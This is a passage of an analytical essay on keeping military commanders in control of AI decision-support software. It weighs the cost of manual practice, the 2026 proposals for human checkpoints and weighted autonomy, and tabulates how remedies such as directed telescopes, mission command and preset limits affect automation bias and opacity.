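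Practice costs output. If a staff plans by hand one day in ten, and produces 40% as much on that day as it would with the software, it loses an average of 6% of its output. Suppose the software then fails for three days, and an unpractised staff would produce nothing in that time:

gain from practice: 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 days' output

break-even: 1.2 ÷ 0.06 = one such failure every 20 days

In a war against an enemy who can jam or corrupt the software, failures might be that common. In peacetime, staff lose very little by practising, because there are no real targets to miss. The calculation also leaves out the mistakes that a practised staff would catch while the software was running, and catching them may matter more than output.

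The gains from automation are easier to measure than its effects on commanders' understanding, so they may attract more attention. According to AFCEA, the US Air Force ran three trials in 2025, called DASH, to see how far AI tools could speed up and improve the decisions of officers who direct air battles. The Royal Australian Air Force reports that in the second trial, AI produced recommendations faster and in greater numbers, with comparable accuracy. An air force deciding how much to rely on such tools would also want to know how well the officers understood the battle and how they managed when the tools were switched off.

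### Two proposals from 2026

The March 2026 white paper on NATO's Lessons Learned Portal calls its remedy "cognitive integration", a phrase with no settled meaning. It could mean a clearer display, software that learns how a commander thinks, or having the commander work through a plan alongside the software. These would need quite different tests, and nobody seems to have published any under that name.

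In the second part of *Losing the Loop* (INSS, April 2026), Annett and Giordano describe five levels of autonomy and the human involvement each requires. When software only gathers data and makes recommendations, people should check the results themselves. Once it carries out tasks, they should be required to review it at fixed points. At the highest level, where nobody oversees individual actions, control has to come from testing before use and limits in doctrine.

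Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm) is a proposed scheme that includes mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold, outputs that people can understand, and a decision log that others can audit. Commanders would allow less autonomy when the risk was high and more when time was short. It is unclear what they should do when the risk is high and time is short, as in a missile attack.

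*Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), published by the same two writers in Breaking Defense a month later, argues that a person's approval of a strike comes too late to matter much, and that stopping for approval at every step would waste the machine's speed. It relies instead on building the commander's intent into the software. This is hard to reconcile with the compulsory checkpoints, though an army could use built-in limits for most decisions and stop only for the most serious.

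The article describes the software's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), where f is how often something changes. The aim of a campaign changes slowly and the pursuit of a passing target changes quickly. A weighting, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part, presumably by multiplication:

S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

S(f) is what the system actually does. A commander worried about civilians might keep the campaign's aim at a weight of 1 and give chasing passing targets a weight of 0.2.

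The idea is still closer to a metaphor than a design. A system can't carry out a fifth of a strike, so a rule must turn the weights into a yes or no, and that rule would determine who dies. The article's diagram also labels S(f) differently, as supervisory constraints. Annett and Giordano say their group is using fuzzy logic, a way of reasoning with degrees of truth, to develop the idea.

*SYNTHComm* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a handbook chapter announced in September, still presents the model as a proposal, and no test of it appears to be public. The checkpoints, at least, would be easy to test. The organizers of an exercise could slip some mistaken targets into the list and compare how many get through with and without the checkpoints.

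### Where the remedies conflict

A commander who uses mission command tells his subordinates that he trusts them, but if he also uses a directed telescope, he sends an observer to check. Simonetti and Tripodi quote a warning that directed telescopes can damage "the vital trust" between a commander and his subordinates. The observer's reports may also tempt the commander to interfere. Before the fighting at Petersburg, Grant told his aides to explain his views to the generals at critical points as well as send back news. This reduced the conflict because a general could expect to learn something from an aide's visit too.

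Slowing a machine to a pace people can follow gives up some of the speed it was meant to provide. Setting limits in advance avoids this but leaves supervisors with less to do, so they need more exercises. Those exercises take up time that the software was supposed to save officers. Explanations can help people find a machine's mistakes, but they can also work against efforts to reduce automation bias, because an explanation that is merely fluent makes people more likely to accept those mistakes.

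The table gives a rough judgement of how each remedy affects each cause. "Active role" covers both intermediate automation and practice without the system.

| Cause | Directed telescope | Mission command | Active role | Reasoning people can follow | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Helps | Helps, since less depends on the top | Little effect | Little effect | Helps while the limits still fit |
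| False indicators | Helps if the observer is independent | Little effect | Little effect | Helps if it shows where figures came from | May worsen it if the limits use the false figures |
| Filtering | Helps on the matter chosen | Helps, since detail stays where people can use it | Helps if people see the original evidence | Helps if it shows what was left out | Little effect |
| Speed | Usually too slow | Helps | May cost time | May cost time | Helps in situations people foresaw |
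| Opacity | Checks results, not reasons | Little effect | Little effect | Helps | Reduces the harm |
| Monitoring | Helps a little, as an outside check | Little effect | Probably helps | Helps with tracing a fault | May worsen it by leaving less to do |
| Automation bias | Helps by supplying separate evidence | Little effect | Helps if people decide first | May help or harm | Reduces the harm |
| Narrow video | Helps, since an observer can ask questions | Helps if the general stays out of it | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
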